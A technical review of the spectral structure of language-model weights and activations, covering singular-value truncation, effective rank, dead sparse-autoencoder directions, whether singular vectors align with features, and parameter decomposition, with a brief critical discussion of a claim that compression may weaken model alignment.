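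In a related experiment with a different result, *Shortcuts in the Tail* removed small singular values from the weight update ΔW and left the original weights intact. The experiment tested three instruction-tuned models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on four classification tasks. Fine-tuned models often learn shortcuts, which are patterns that usually give the right answer in the training data but fail for some groups of examples. Keeping only the largest singular values of the update reduced the resulting gap between groups for every model and task, by up to a factor of five on a collection of online comments. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

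The BERT result can still be right, because a direction can be strong in the update ΔW but weak in the full matrix. If the largest singular value of ΔW is 0.5 and those of the original matrix are mostly above 1, the update's strongest direction may be near the bottom of the combined spectrum. Removing the smallest tenth of the fine-tuned matrix's singular values could then delete the main thing the model learned in fine-tuning, while removing the small singular values of ΔW would preserve it.

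### When removal improves a model

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, reported that removing small singular values could improve a language model. Their method, layer-selective rank reduction (LASER), replaces selected weight matrices in a trained model with low-rank approximations, without further training. They found many matrices that tolerated the removal of well over 90% of their directions, and in some cases the reduced model did much better than the original on the test task.

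LASER searches for a matrix and a rank that work well for each model and dataset, rather than removing small singular values throughout the model. According to *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024), the gains on reasoning tasks came from truncating feed-forward matrices in relatively deep layers. Such a search can find matrices where removing small singular values helps, even if removing them from most other matrices does harm. This is compatible with Fan's results for Qwen3-0.6B, where prediction error rose even when the query and key matrices kept half their directions.

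*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* also offers an explanation for the gains. When LASER corrected an answer, the full model had often predicted a generic word. For example, a model might complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "the", which often follows "in", instead of "Paris". If the small components of deep feed-forward matrices promote common continuations, removing them could let the model predict the more specific answer.

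In that case, the small components contain something the model has learned that is unhelpful on these tests. In ordinary text, "the" is often the right word after "in", so removing these components could raise perplexity while improving accuracy on factual questions. The results for LASER and Pythia could then differ because one study measured success on selected tasks and the other measured prediction of ordinary text.

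Staats and colleagues propose another explanation for the conflicting results, which is that the models differed in fine-tuning. Hsu and colleagues, who found small singular values to be essential, fine-tuned their models before compressing them, whereas Sharma and colleagues tested LASER without additional fine-tuning. The BERT experiment fits this explanation, but it doesn't rule out that the selective search or the choice of test could account for the difference.

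Small singular values can also contain harmful noise. Staats et al. (2024), in *Boundary Between Noise and Information Applied to Filtering Neural Network Weight Matrices*, developed a filter that removes small singular values and shrinks the large ones, because noise tends to inflate the singular values of learned directions. The filter significantly improved performance on new data for networks trained with some wrong labels. Such networks partly memorise the wrong labels, so it makes sense that they would gain more from removing small singular values than networks trained on clean data.

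### The warning about alignment

Alignment training teaches a language model to behave as its developers intend, for example by refusing dangerous requests. In their 2024 preprint and its February 2025 revision, Staats and colleagues warned that removing small singular values from an aligned model "may compromise model alignment". If they are right, compressing a chat model this way could cause damage that doesn't show up in ordinary performance tests.

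But Staats and colleagues extrapolated this warning from task fine-tuning. Their evidence is that BERT got worse at answering the yes/no questions in BoolQ. They didn't test whether removing singular values from a chat model makes it refuse fewer harmful requests or become less honest. Applying the BoolQ result to alignment assumes that alignment training and task fine-tuning change the same part of the spectrum. The abstract of the NeurIPS version leaves the warning out.

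They also suggest that alignment could explain LASER's gains. Alignment training can make a model worse at some reasoning tasks, so removing its effects might restore the lost performance. This explanation could apply only to models that have had alignment training. If it is correct, those models should become less aligned as their reasoning improves, which could be tested by measuring alignment and reasoning in the same model.

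To test the warning, researchers would need to separate a specific loss of alignment from general damage. They could remove the smallest singular values from one copy of a chat model, then remove other directions from a second copy until its perplexity had risen by the same amount. If the first copy complied with many more harmful requests than the second, that would be evidence that the model's alignment depended especially on small singular values. If both copies changed equally, the result would be little evidence of where in the spectrum alignment is located.

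## Do activations use fewer dimensions than the weights allow?

Activations often vary in fewer dimensions than the weights allow. The clearest case is attention output, which has an effective rank of about 60% of the width in several language models. This finding has helped researchers train better sparse autoencoders, but it doesn't show that attention outputs contain few features.

### How weights and inputs combine

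Suppose a weight matrix W receives activation vectors with covariance matrix Σ, which records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. The covariance matrix of the outputs is

WΣWᵀ.

The square roots of the eigenvalues of the outputs' covariance matrix are the outputs' standard deviations along perpendicular directions. These standard deviations determine the effective rank of the centred outputs (the outputs minus their average). If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the centred outputs have the same effective rank as W. Otherwise, their effective rank also depends on the directions in which the inputs vary most.

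The spectra of the weights and the inputs don't together determine the spectrum of the outputs. Suppose W has singular values 4 and 1, and the inputs have standard deviations 4 and 1, in either order, along its two input singular vectors. If the inputs vary more along the vector with the larger singular value, the outputs have standard deviations 16 and 1 and an effective rank of 1.25. If they vary more along the other vector, both output standard deviations are 4 and the effective rank is 2. The weights and the inputs each have an effective rank of 1.65 in both cases.

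### Queries and keys

*Loki* (Singhania, Singh et al., 2024) measured the keys of 11 language models on three collections of text, counting how many perpendicular directions were needed to hold 90% of the variance in each attention head. For keys with 128 dimensions, the average was around 80. It would be 116 if the variance were spread evenly. The count was lower in early layers and hardly changed between text collections. The count usually rose after the model applied rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. *Efficient Low Rank Attention for Long-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports rapidly falling singular values for the queries and keys of Qwen2.5-7B and a long-context version of Llama 3 8B.

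Some heads use far fewer dimensions. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied heads that attend to a token a fixed distance back, such as the previous token. The heads came from Gemma-7B, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and each gave an average of at least 10% of its attention to the token at one fixed distance between 0 and 4. In each model, the strongest direction held more than 90% of the energy of these heads' queries, keys or both, averaged over the heads. The weight matrices and the activations entering them had much higher ranks, so the low rank must come from how the two combine.

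Cheng and colleagues found two ways this happens in the first layer. In Gemma and Llama, the token embeddings lie roughly on a cone, so they share a component along its axis, and the query and key matrices respond mainly to that component. They attribute the effect in Qwen to a large constant vector that the layer adds to every query and key. In both cases, all tokens get nearly the same query or key, so the rotation by position determines where the head attends. This suits a head that selects tokens by position, and the pattern persisted when the prompts consisted of random tokens.

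However, Cheng and colleagues didn't subtract the average before computing these spectra. Suppose the average key has 95% of the energy and the remaining 5% is spread evenly over 128 dimensions. One direction is then enough to capture 95% of the energy, but after subtracting the average, it takes 122 directions to capture 95% of what is left. So a nearly rank-one key matrix shows that the average dominates, but the differences between tokens could still use every dimension.

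A low rank also doesn't mean that a model has dimensions to spare. In *Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity*, Xie, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained models with queries and keys of half the usual width. Perplexity rose from 17.3 to 20.9 in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, and from 4.66 to 6.03 in Qwen3-0.6B. When they instead kept the full width but let each query and key use only its largest coordinates (8 of 64 in GPT-2 and 16 of 128 in Qwen3), perplexity rose only to 18.3 and 4.81. A token seems to need few coordinates at a time, as long as other tokens can use different ones. Xie and colleagues didn't measure the rank of the keys in these models, so the comparison with Singhania and colleagues is indirect. But Singhania and colleagues' method for speeding up attention also keeps the weaker directions. It uses the strongest 25–50% of directions to pick promising tokens, then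 uses all the directions to compute those tokens' final scores.

### The low rank of attention outputs

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, compared the output of attention, the output of the feed-forward step, and the activation vector passed to the next layer. At each of these three sites in a layer, they collected 10 million activation vectors, subtracted the average and computed the effective rank from σ. They left out rare vectors of extreme length because a few can distort the spectrum.

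Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the width, compared with around 90% for feed-forward outputs and activation vectors. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the attention output's effective rank averaged 2,523 out of 4,096 across five separate samples of 10 million vectors, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Replacing the attention output with zero raises the prediction loss, and keeping the strongest 39% of its directions undid 99% of that rise. The same recovery required 95% of the directions in the feed-forward output and 97% in the activation vector.

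Wang and colleagues describe the pattern as universal, but their additional results are less uniform. The figures below show the effective rank in middle layers as a percentage of the width.

| Model and text | Attention output | Feed-forward output | Activation vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, mixed English | 67% | 92% | 85% |
| Pythia-160M, mixed English | 57% | 77% | 86% |
| Pythia-2.8B, mixed English | 65% | 88% | 91% |
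| Qwen3-4B, mixed English | 44% | 58% | 39% |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 58% | 87% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B, computer code | 59% | 85% | 49% |

Attention outputs have a lower effective rank than feed-forward outputs in all six rows, but in two of them the activation vector has the lowest. The activation vector's effective rank in Qwen3-8B also depends heavily on the text. It can also differ between models of the same width. *DOTRESIZE* (Verma, Murray and Duh, 2026) compresses Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B, both 4,096 wide, and reports how many directions hold 99% of the variance. Mistral needed far fewer in many early layers.

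To find out where the low rank comes from, Wang and colleagues separated the contributions of the attention heads and the output matrix W. Let z be the combined output of all the heads and e a direction of length one in the attention output. The variance along e is

‖v‖² · Var(⟨v, z⟩/‖v‖), with v = Wᵀe.

The first factor measures how strongly the matrix passes on a direction, and the second measures how much the heads' outputs vary along it. The strongest directions followed the heads' outputs, while the drop among the weakest came mainly from the matrix. Wang and colleagues suggest that the heads write into overlapping subspaces. Llama's 32 heads have 128 dimensions each, just enough to fill its width of 4,096, so any overlap leaves some directions with little signal.

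The shapes of the matrices could explain part of the gap without any learning. Llama's attention output matrix is square, and before training it is random. If the inputs varied equally in all directions, the outputs of such a matrix would have an effective rank of about 80% of the width, compared with about 96% for a random matrix with the shape of the down matrix. Staats and colleagues found no significant outliers in the attention output matrix of Llama's block 10, so its weak directions may be largely those of a random square matrix. Measuring the same sites in an untrained model would show how much of the gap training creates.

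### Dead directions in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder starts with random directions and adjusts them during training. In the common TopK version, only the k directions that respond most strongly to an activation vector are active. A direction that is never among them gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it can't improve. Wang and colleagues count a direction as dead if it is never active in 10 million tokens.

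They examined a public collection of autoencoders for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Sites with a lower effective rank had more dead directions. This applied to the attention outputs of all layers and the feed-forward outputs of the last two. They then trained their own autoencoders with different settings. The table shows what share of the 32,768 directions were dead.

| Site in Llama 3.1 8B | Effective rank | 32 active | 64 active | 128 active |
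|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output, layer 7 | 2,351 | 90% | 76% | 57% |
| Attention output, layer 15 | 2,506 | 80% | 55% | 26% |
| Attention output, layer 23 | 2,654 | 70% | 57% | 39% |
| Activation vector, layer 7 | 3,664 | 7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Activation vector, layer 15 | 3,611 | 46% | 8% | 0.1% |
| Activation vector, layer 23 | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Attention outputs clearly have a larger share of dead directions, but effective rank predicts that share poorly within each type of site. The three activation vectors have nearly the same effective rank, yet with 32 active directions, their share of dead directions ranges from 0.3% to 46%. Allowing more active directions also greatly reduces the number of dead ones, even though the activations are unchanged.

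Wang and colleagues propose a remedy that changes only the autoencoder's initialization. They project its random starting directions onto the space spanned by the 768 singular vectors of the centred activations with the largest singular values. Without this projection, a random direction in 4,096 dimensions has only about 19% of its squared length in that space. The encoder and decoder start with the same projected directions, which training can later move out of the space.

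With 32,768 directions and 50 active at a time, starting the directions in the subspace where the activations vary most reduced the average number of dead directions from 16,144 to 4. It also reduced the reconstruction error, relative to the activations' variance, from 0.334 to 0.317. Starting in a random subspace made the results worse, so the benefit comes from the choice of subspace.

This is the clearest case so far of an effective-rank measurement leading to a better method for finding features, but the improvement over existing methods is modest. AuxK, an older method that trains dead directions on whatever the active ones fail to reconstruct, already reduced the number of dead directions to 55 and the error to 0.322. With a million directions, the new starting point alone left more dead directions than AuxK did, though it reconstructed the activations better. The dead share fell from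 87% to below 1% only when Wang and colleagues also switched to the optimiser SparseAdam, which doesn't update inactive directions with outdated gradients.

The method had little effect on the activation vector in layer 15. It also failed when the autoencoder started with many active directions and gradually reduced their number, apparently because the directions drifted out of the chosen space early in training.

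The extra directions seem to be about as interpretable as the others. In a blind rating of 50 directions from each method, 31 from the new method and 30 from the standard one had a clear pattern with at most two exceptions. If about 60% of live directions are interpretable with either method, the new method, which has twice as many live directions, finds about twice as many interpretable ones. Some of these could be duplicates or parts of a single feature.

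### When the average is the problem

Low rank isn't the only possible cause of dead directions. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that identical autoencoders had almost no dead directions on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. They trace the difference to the average activation μ. Before training, the response of a direction w to an activation x is

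⟨w, x⟩ = ⟨w, μ⟩ + ⟨w, x − μ⟩.

Only the second term depends on the input. If μ is large, directions that point away from it always give a negative response, which the ReLU sets to zero. Directions that point strongly along μ give the largest responses for every input, so the rest never become active.

Simon and colleagues summarise this with the ratio γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ here is the list of the coordinates' standard deviations. For normally distributed activations and a test on 100,000 samples, they derive that the ReLU alone leaves a share of about

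Φ(−4.26/γ)

of the directions dead at the start, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is practically zero for γ = 1 and about 20% for γ = 5. Competition for the top k places adds many more. With 64 active directions out of 8,192, their approximation gives about 94% for γ = 5.

Across 454 model-layer combinations, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with deaths from the ReLU and 0.89 with deaths from the competition. Subtracting the average activation reduced the initial share of dead directions from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, and from 83% to nearly zero on the protein model ESM3. A few layers, mostly in protein and genomic models, still had dead directions because their variance was concentrated in a few dimensions. Rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction removed these too. Low rank can therefore cause dead directions by itself, but the average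 mattered much more in this broader set of models.

It isn't clear which cause dominates in language-model attention outputs, and Wang and colleagues leave the causal mechanism open. They subtracted the average activation to measure effective rank, but the autoencoder they describe takes the original activations as input, and its biases start at zero. The remedy projects the autoencoder's starting directions onto the 768 strongest directions of variation, which would also remove their overlap with any part of the average outside that space. It could therefore work partly by reducing the influence of the average. Training autoencoders on centred and uncentred activations, each with and without the projected start, would separate the two effects.

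### Why few dimensions can hold many features

Suppose the activation vector is h = Wf, where the columns of W are now feature directions and f contains the feature values. The covariance of h is then WCWᵀ, where C is the covariance of f. The activations can therefore have low effective rank because the features occur together, or because a few of them vary much more than the rest.

Rare features add very little variance. Suppose one feature is present half the time and a thousand others are each present in one token out of 100,000. All the features are perpendicular and have the value 1 when present. The common feature has a variance of 0.25, while the thousand rare ones have a combined variance of only 0.01. The participation ratio is 1.08, so it barely reflects the rare features, while the effective rank is about 580.

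Directions with little variance can also matter for predictions. Verma and colleagues tested SliceGPT, a compression method that removes the directions in which a model's activations vary least. Cutting 20% of the width raised the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B from 6.24 to 11.25. SliceGPT's choice of directions minimises the squared error in the activations, but the researchers' own method, which merges the signal from removed dimensions into the remaining ones, reached a lower perplexity of 10.24. On Mistral-7B, SliceGPT did slightly better than their method.

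Correlated features can share dimensions with less harm than independent ones. In the simplest case, two features always have the same value a, and both have the direction 1/√2 in a single dimension. Reading either feature along its direction gives

½a + ½a = a.

Half of the reading is interference from the other feature, and the result is exactly right.

Prieto and colleagues generalise this to N features in m dimensions. If the feature values vary in at most m dimensions, a network without a ReLU can reconstruct them perfectly. The interference in feature i, after centring, is then (1 − ‖w_i‖²)f_i, so it always moves the readout towards the correct value. The earlier lower limit of N − m on the total error of linear readouts doesn't apply, because it assumed uncorrelated features.

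This arrangement also needs smaller weights. The squared lengths of its feature directions sum to m, whereas keeping N features distinct with a ReLU requires directions of length close to one, whose squared lengths sum to about N. Weight decay therefore favours the shared arrangement. In the model that Prieto and colleagues trained on 10,000 words from Wikipedia, words with related meanings clustered clearly at a width of 200. The clusters weakened at a width of 800 and returned when training included weight decay.

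Correlated features need not be a single feature, because the network can use their correlation and still tell them apart. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members were too rare to get nearly separate dimensions, and the network reconstructed them badly when each appeared alone. In 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles", the surrounding words improved its reconstruction. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false signal.

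In a model of width 800, a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words at a threshold of 0.5, and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder. By this standard, the layer represented at least 4,595 words in 800 dimensions. These are toy models whose features are known words. Prieto and colleagues also don't have a full theory of when a network relies on sharing rather than filtering out interference.

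Even without correlations, an effective rank of 60% leaves room for many features. If the attention output in Llama 3.1 8B really had only 2,523 dimensions, it could still represent a million features in random directions, but the earlier guarantee for typical inputs would allow about 16 of them to be active at once instead of 26.

### Choosing a site, dictionary size or training budget

Computing a spectrum of the activations takes little compute compared with training an autoencoder, and it can show when a standard random initialization is likely to waste directions. The ratio γ takes even less compute and is better supported across different kinds of models. It makes sense to subtract the average first, then check whether the remaining variance is concentrated.

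Effective rank is a weaker reason to prefer one site over another. A site with high effective rank may be easier to train on, but the features a researcher wants could be in the attention output, where better preparation can remove most of the training difficulty.

The results of Wang and colleagues are evidence against any simple rule that bases dictionary size on rank. At the attention output of layer 15, where the effective rank was 2,506, an autoencoder with 16,384 directions and 32 active at a time had about 5,100 live directions, while one with 65,536 directions and 128 active at a time had about 41,200. The effective rank doesn't determine the best size for the starting subspace either, since anything from 256 to 2,048 dimensions worked well at this site.

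Wang and colleagues trained every autoencoder on 800 million tokens, so their results don't show whether sites with a low effective rank need more training. Simon and colleagues found that more training doesn't work well as a fix for a large average activation. In the worst cases, 75–90% of directions were still dead after two million steps, because the autoencoder's bias learned the average so slowly.

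Researchers still need to test whether a choice based on effective rank finds more real features with the same compute. Counting dead directions isn't enough. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), one comparison method had only two dead directions but recovered features less accurately than the proposed method. Reconstruction error is also inadequate, because recovering rare features reduces it only slightly. A better test would use activations with known features, vary their effective rank while keeping the average fixed, and measure how many of the features each autoencoder recovers.

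## Do singular vectors line up with features?

Singular vectors match feature directions when the features are nearly perpendicular and clearly differ in strength. Small networks with an attention head can learn this arrangement, and some heads in GPT-2 and Pythia behave as if they had learned it too. Singular vectors can't match every feature a layer represents, because a matrix has too few of them and they are all perpendicular to one another.

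### What the algebra allows

Let W be the matrix of feature directions again. The length of a direction is the feature's strength, meaning how far the feature moves the activation vector when its value is 1. If all the directions are perpendicular and have different lengths, the output singular vectors of W are these directions scaled to length one, and the singular values are the original lengths.

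Two equally strong features at an angle give a different result. Suppose both directions have length one and their inner product is c. The frame operator F = w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ then satisfies

F(w₁ + w₂) = (1 + c)(w₁ + w₂) and F(w₁ − w₂) = (1 − c)(w₁ − w₂).

The singular vectors therefore point along the sum and difference of the two features whenever their overlap is nonzero. With an overlap of c = 0.1, the features are 84 degrees apart, but each singular vector is more than 40 degrees from both.

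A difference in strength mostly fixes this misalignment. If w₁ is twice as long as w₂ and the angle between them stays the same, one singular vector is within 2 degrees of w₁ and the other is within 8 degrees of w₂. The alignment depends on the size of the overlap relative to the gap between the squared strengths.

When the spectrum is flat, the frame operator is a multiple of the identity, so any m perpendicular directions are a valid set of singular vectors, and the set that software returns is arbitrary. A flat spectrum also minimises the total overlap between unit-length feature directions, so if a network packed its features with as little overlap as possible, its singular vectors would give no information about the features' directions.

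W has only m singular vectors on the output side, so at most m features can each be a separate singular vector. Two features that point in opposite directions can share one, because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. That raises the limit to 2m, or 8,192 features for the activation vector of Llama 3.1 8B.

The matrices in a trained model are not W, but similar conditions apply to them. Suppose a weight matrix M detects input features with directions a_i and writes output features with directions b_i, all of length one, with strengths s_i:

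M = Σ s_i b_i a_iᵀ.

This sum is a singular value decomposition only if the a_i are perpendicular to one another and the b_i are too. The decomposition is unique only if the strengths differ. These conditions are easier to meet than those for W, because one matrix may use only a few of the features in the activation vector.

### Singular vectors as lists of tokens

Beren Millidge and Sid Black tried this on GPT-2 in 2022. They decomposed feed-forward matrices and the combined value and output matrices of attention heads, then multiplied the singular vectors by the token matrix to see which tokens scored highest. Many of the token lists had an obvious theme.

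A shared theme among a singular vector's top-scoring tokens is weak evidence that the vector is a feature. Related tokens tend to have similar rows in the token matrix, so a vector close to one of those rows will score highly on the whole group. Shi and colleagues grade evidence about features on a scale, and claims near the top require researchers to change the feature and measure how the model's behaviour changes.

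Later studies came closer to that standard. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) reviews several of them, including one in which Ahmad and colleagues reported that a single attention head can perform several independent computations, which researchers can switch on or off along individual singular directions. These studies mostly assumed that singular vectors align with features, and Franco and colleagues set out to explain why they should.

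### A toy model with an attention head

Franco and colleagues added an attention head to the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, so that they could observe the features and the singular vectors together. The head scores a query token r against a key token s as

rᵀΩs,

where Ω is the product of the query and key matrices. The experimenters choose which pairs of features should attract attention, for example feature 0 in the query and feature 1 in the key. The network then learns its feature directions and Ω together, so that it both reconstructs its inputs and matches the chosen attention pattern.

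With 20 features in ten dimensions and no head, the features formed ten opposite pairs. When the head had to respond to one pair of features, Ω ended up with a single large singular value, and the two corresponding singular vectors lined up with those two features. Both features also became perpendicular to all the others, and each took up its own dimension. The other 18 shared the remaining eight dimensions, so they were still in superposition and more crowded than before.

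The result also held for many pairs at once. In a model with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs of interest, all 40 features in those pairs lined up with singular vectors. During training, the pairs aligned in order of their influence on attention, from most to least.

But these experiments avoided the hardest case in the algebra, where two pairs have equal strengths. In that case, any rotation of their singular vectors within the plane they span is equally valid, so even a perfectly trained head could show no alignment. The experiments gave each of the 20 pairs a different target strength, ranging from 26 down to 7. The features were also more common than is typical in a language model. Each was present about half the time by default, and alignment disappeared when features were present less than about 4% of the time, because the training data then had too few examples of each pair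 for the head to learn them.

Franco and colleagues also gave the head more pairs than it had dimensions. With five dimensions and up to ten pairs, most singular vectors still matched one pair each, but the pairs with the weakest targets all shared the singular vector with the smallest singular value. Effective-rank measures therefore give the least weight to the most crowded direction in this model.

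### The conditions for alignment

The main theorem concerns a head that should respond to one pair of features, with directions x₁ in the query and y₁ in the key. Ideally, the score would be 1 for this pair of features and 0 for every other. With more features than dimensions, no Ω can achieve this exactly, and the least-squares solution is

Ω = F_X⁻¹ x₁ y₁ᵀ F_Y⁻¹,

where F_X and F_Y are the frame operators of the query and key features. Franco and colleagues use this matrix, up to scale, as the target. They prove that with unlimited data, a head trained to reproduce its attention pattern must recover it exactly:

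1. If two heads always produce the same attention, their scores for a given query can differ only by a constant that is the same for every key.
2. Subtracting the score of one key from the others removes this constant.
3. The random queries and the differences between keys vary in every direction, so the two matrices must be equal.

The rank-one form therefore comes from the target, and the theorem proves that training has no other best solution. It doesn't prove that a head trained on another rule would have this form.

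The singular vectors of this Ω point along F_X⁻¹x₁ and F_Y⁻¹y₁. For uncorrelated features with equal variance, these are the directions of the best linear probes, which can differ from the directions of the features themselves. In the earlier example with w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), F⁻¹w₁ is (1, −0.75). This probe reads the first feature without interference, and its cosine similarity with w₁ is 0.8. If the features form a tight frame, F is a multiple of the identity, so each probe points in the same direction as its feature.

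A second theorem allows small departures from a tight frame. It bounds the angle between singular vector and feature in terms of the largest singular value of E, where each frame operator is a multiple of I + E. When E is the same size for queries and keys, the bound is informative only if this value is below about 0.11. Franco and colleagues used sparse autoencoder directions to estimate the value for GPT-2 and got 10 to 55, depending on the layer, so the theorem doesn't cover that model.

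An experiment beyond the bound used a ten-dimensional toy model whose features were fixed and stretched along a random direction by amounts in GPT-2's range. Only the head was trained. The average cosine similarity between each feature and its best-matching singular vector stayed above 0.75. A random direction in ten dimensions already has a similarity of about 0.61 with the closest of ten perpendicular vectors, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. Multiplying the singular vectors by the frame operator improved the match considerably. In a real model, where the frame operator is unknown, the covariance of the activations could be used instead if the features are roughly uncorrelated and vary equally.

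The last theorem explains why the features of interest become perpendicular. It holds the head fixed and adds a penalty for overlap between features. If some perpendicular arrangement fits the attention targets as well as any other arrangement, the best solution is perpendicular.

### A test for real models

Nobody knows the true feature directions in GPT-2, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment. The singular value decomposition splits each attention score into one term per singular direction:

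rᵀΩs = Σ_k ⟨r, u_k⟩ σ_k ⟨v_k, s⟩.

If singular vectors are features, and a pair of tokens contains only a few of the features that a head responds to, then only a few terms in the decomposition of their attention score should be large. The decomposition uses the difference between a token's score and the average score of the other tokens, because attention depends on how the scores compare.

The experiments used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary", and covered heads that earlier work had identified as part of this computation. By the end of training, one to four singular directions were typically enough to account for a head's preference for a token in Pythia-160M. The number had fallen during training, as in the toy model. Most heads in GPT-2 also needed few directions.

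Low rank can't explain the sparsity, because randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values made it disappear. The largest terms also often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values, which is further evidence that a small singular value can belong to a direction the model relies on.

However, the count can make a head look simpler than it is, because terms can be negative. Franco and colleagues counted the fewest terms whose sum reaches the total. If one term is 5 and many others add up to −4, the total is 1. The first term alone reaches it, so the count is one, even though the other terms cancelled most of the first.

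Sparsity also doesn't show what a direction represents. A singular vector could represent a fixed mixture of features that tend to occur together, or a component that nearly all tokens share, like the one that drives the position-based heads in Gemma and Llama. The comparison with a random rotation rules out chance, but it doesn't show whether a singular vector matches a single feature or one of these alternatives. The results make singular vectors of attention heads good candidates for features, and researchers can test them by intervening on one at a time.

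### Eigenvectors of bilinear layers

In a feed-forward step, the nonlinearity acts between the matrices, so the singular vectors of any one matrix describe only part of the computation. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, got around this by removing the SiLU. A bilinear layer computes (Ax) ⊙ (Bx) and multiplies the result by a down matrix. Each neuron's activation is then a product of two weighted sums of the inputs, so the layer's output along any chosen direction has the form

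xᵀQx = Σ λ_i ⟨v_i, x⟩²,

where Q is a symmetric matrix calculated from the weights, and λ_i and v_i are its eigenvalues and perpendicular eigenvectors. Nothing is lost in this step. According to Pearce and colleagues, such layers perform only slightly worse than the usual gated ones in language models.

In a small classifier of handwritten digits, the top eigenvectors looked like strokes of the digit, and the top eigenvectors from different training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%.

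The language experiments used three transformers with 6, 12 and 16 layers. Sparse autoencoders supplied the output features, each of which had its own Q. A single eigenvector predicted an output feature's activation with an average correlation of about 0.65. With two eigenvectors, most features had a correlation above 0.75. These figures cover only inputs on which the feature was active, and the correlations were generally lower elsewhere. At a correlation of 0.75, the prediction explains only 56% of the variance.

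The eigenvectors need not be features even when the approximation is good. Suppose an output feature should appear only when two input features, with perpendicular unit vectors a and b, are both present. The natural formula is ⟨a, x⟩⟨b, x⟩. Its matrix is Q = ½(abᵀ + baᵀ), whose eigenvectors are (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, with eigenvalues ½ and −½. One input feature alone activates both eigenvectors equally, and their contributions cancel.

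Pearce and colleagues found almost exactly this in one of their models. One output feature was active on negations such as "not" and promoted positive words such as "good". It depended on both a negation feature and a negative-sentiment feature, and its Q had two dominant eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. The eigenvectors showed how the layer combined these two features, but someone with only the eigenvectors would have seen sums and differences of the features instead of "negation" and "negative sentiment" separately. Pearce and colleagues expect eigenvectors to be harder to interpret when Q has many large eigenvalues, because eigenvectors must be at right angles to each other, and they suggest sparse methods without that restriction.

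### Parameter decomposition

The parameter decomposition method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices, each of which reads one direction and writes another. A singular value decomposition does this too, but its reading directions must be perpendicular to one another, and so must its writing directions. Parameter decomposition doesn't require this, and it can use more components than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can represent mechanisms that act on features in superposition.

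If the components don't have to be orthogonal, the decomposition is no longer unique. If a matrix equals BAᵀ, it also equals (BR)(R⁻¹Aᵀ) for any invertible R, and the new columns give a different set of rank-one components. The method therefore selects a decomposition using the model's behaviour. The components must add up to the original weights, and as few as possible should matter for any one input, so that removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output almost unchanged.

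Parameter decomposition has had three main versions. Attribution-based parameter decomposition used gradients to estimate which components mattered for an input. Each component was as large as the whole model, so the method needed a lot of compute. Stochastic parameter decomposition switched to rank-one components and weakened the supposedly unimportant ones at random. Random weakening can miss combinations in which small errors add up, so the third version, by Bushnaq and colleagues, searches for the most damaging combination instead.

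Bushnaq and colleagues applied their version of the decomposition to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders, which are sparse networks that imitate a feed-forward step, and its components were about as interpretable. Attention components usually spanned several heads. For example, one query component responded to some forms of "to be", and together with a key component it detected phrases such as "it is". Decomposing one head at a time could find only fragments of such a mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model's predictions about emotions by hand, which is stronger evidence than readable descriptions alone.

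It is still uncertain whether a model's weights are a sum of separate mechanisms. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, give a simple counterexample in which two features point in opposite directions along one dimension and the next layer has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both, so the two mechanisms share one component. In less regular arrangements, features share weights only partly, and Olah and colleagues suspect that the shared weight is often closer to the maximum of the separate mechanisms' weights than to their sum.

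Activations can also help narrow the choice. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decompose activations and weights together and tie each weight component to the activation features it reads or writes. They demonstrated this on Qwen3-8B, a model more than a hundred times larger than the one Bushnaq and colleagues used. But the components then depend on how well the method finds activation features, a problem that weight-based methods were meant to avoid.

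### Interference weights

A model's weights would be hard to read even if we knew the feature directions exactly. The virtual weight from one feature to another measures how strongly the first promotes the second, and is calculated by multiplying the weights along the path between them. Suppose a network should copy five features but has to pass them through two dimensions, where their directions form a regular pentagon. The virtual weight from each feature to itself is 1, but it is 0.31 to each neighbour and −0.81 to each of the other two. The 20 weights between different features are side effects of sharing two dimensions, and Anthropic's researchers call them interference weights.

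Olah and colleagues propose two definitions of an interference weight. It can be the difference between the actual virtual weight and the one the network would have with unlimited room, or a virtual weight that doesn't reduce the prediction loss. When they trained two toy models with different random seeds, only the useful weights agreed between the models. In a harder example, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so deleting small weights couldn't separate them.

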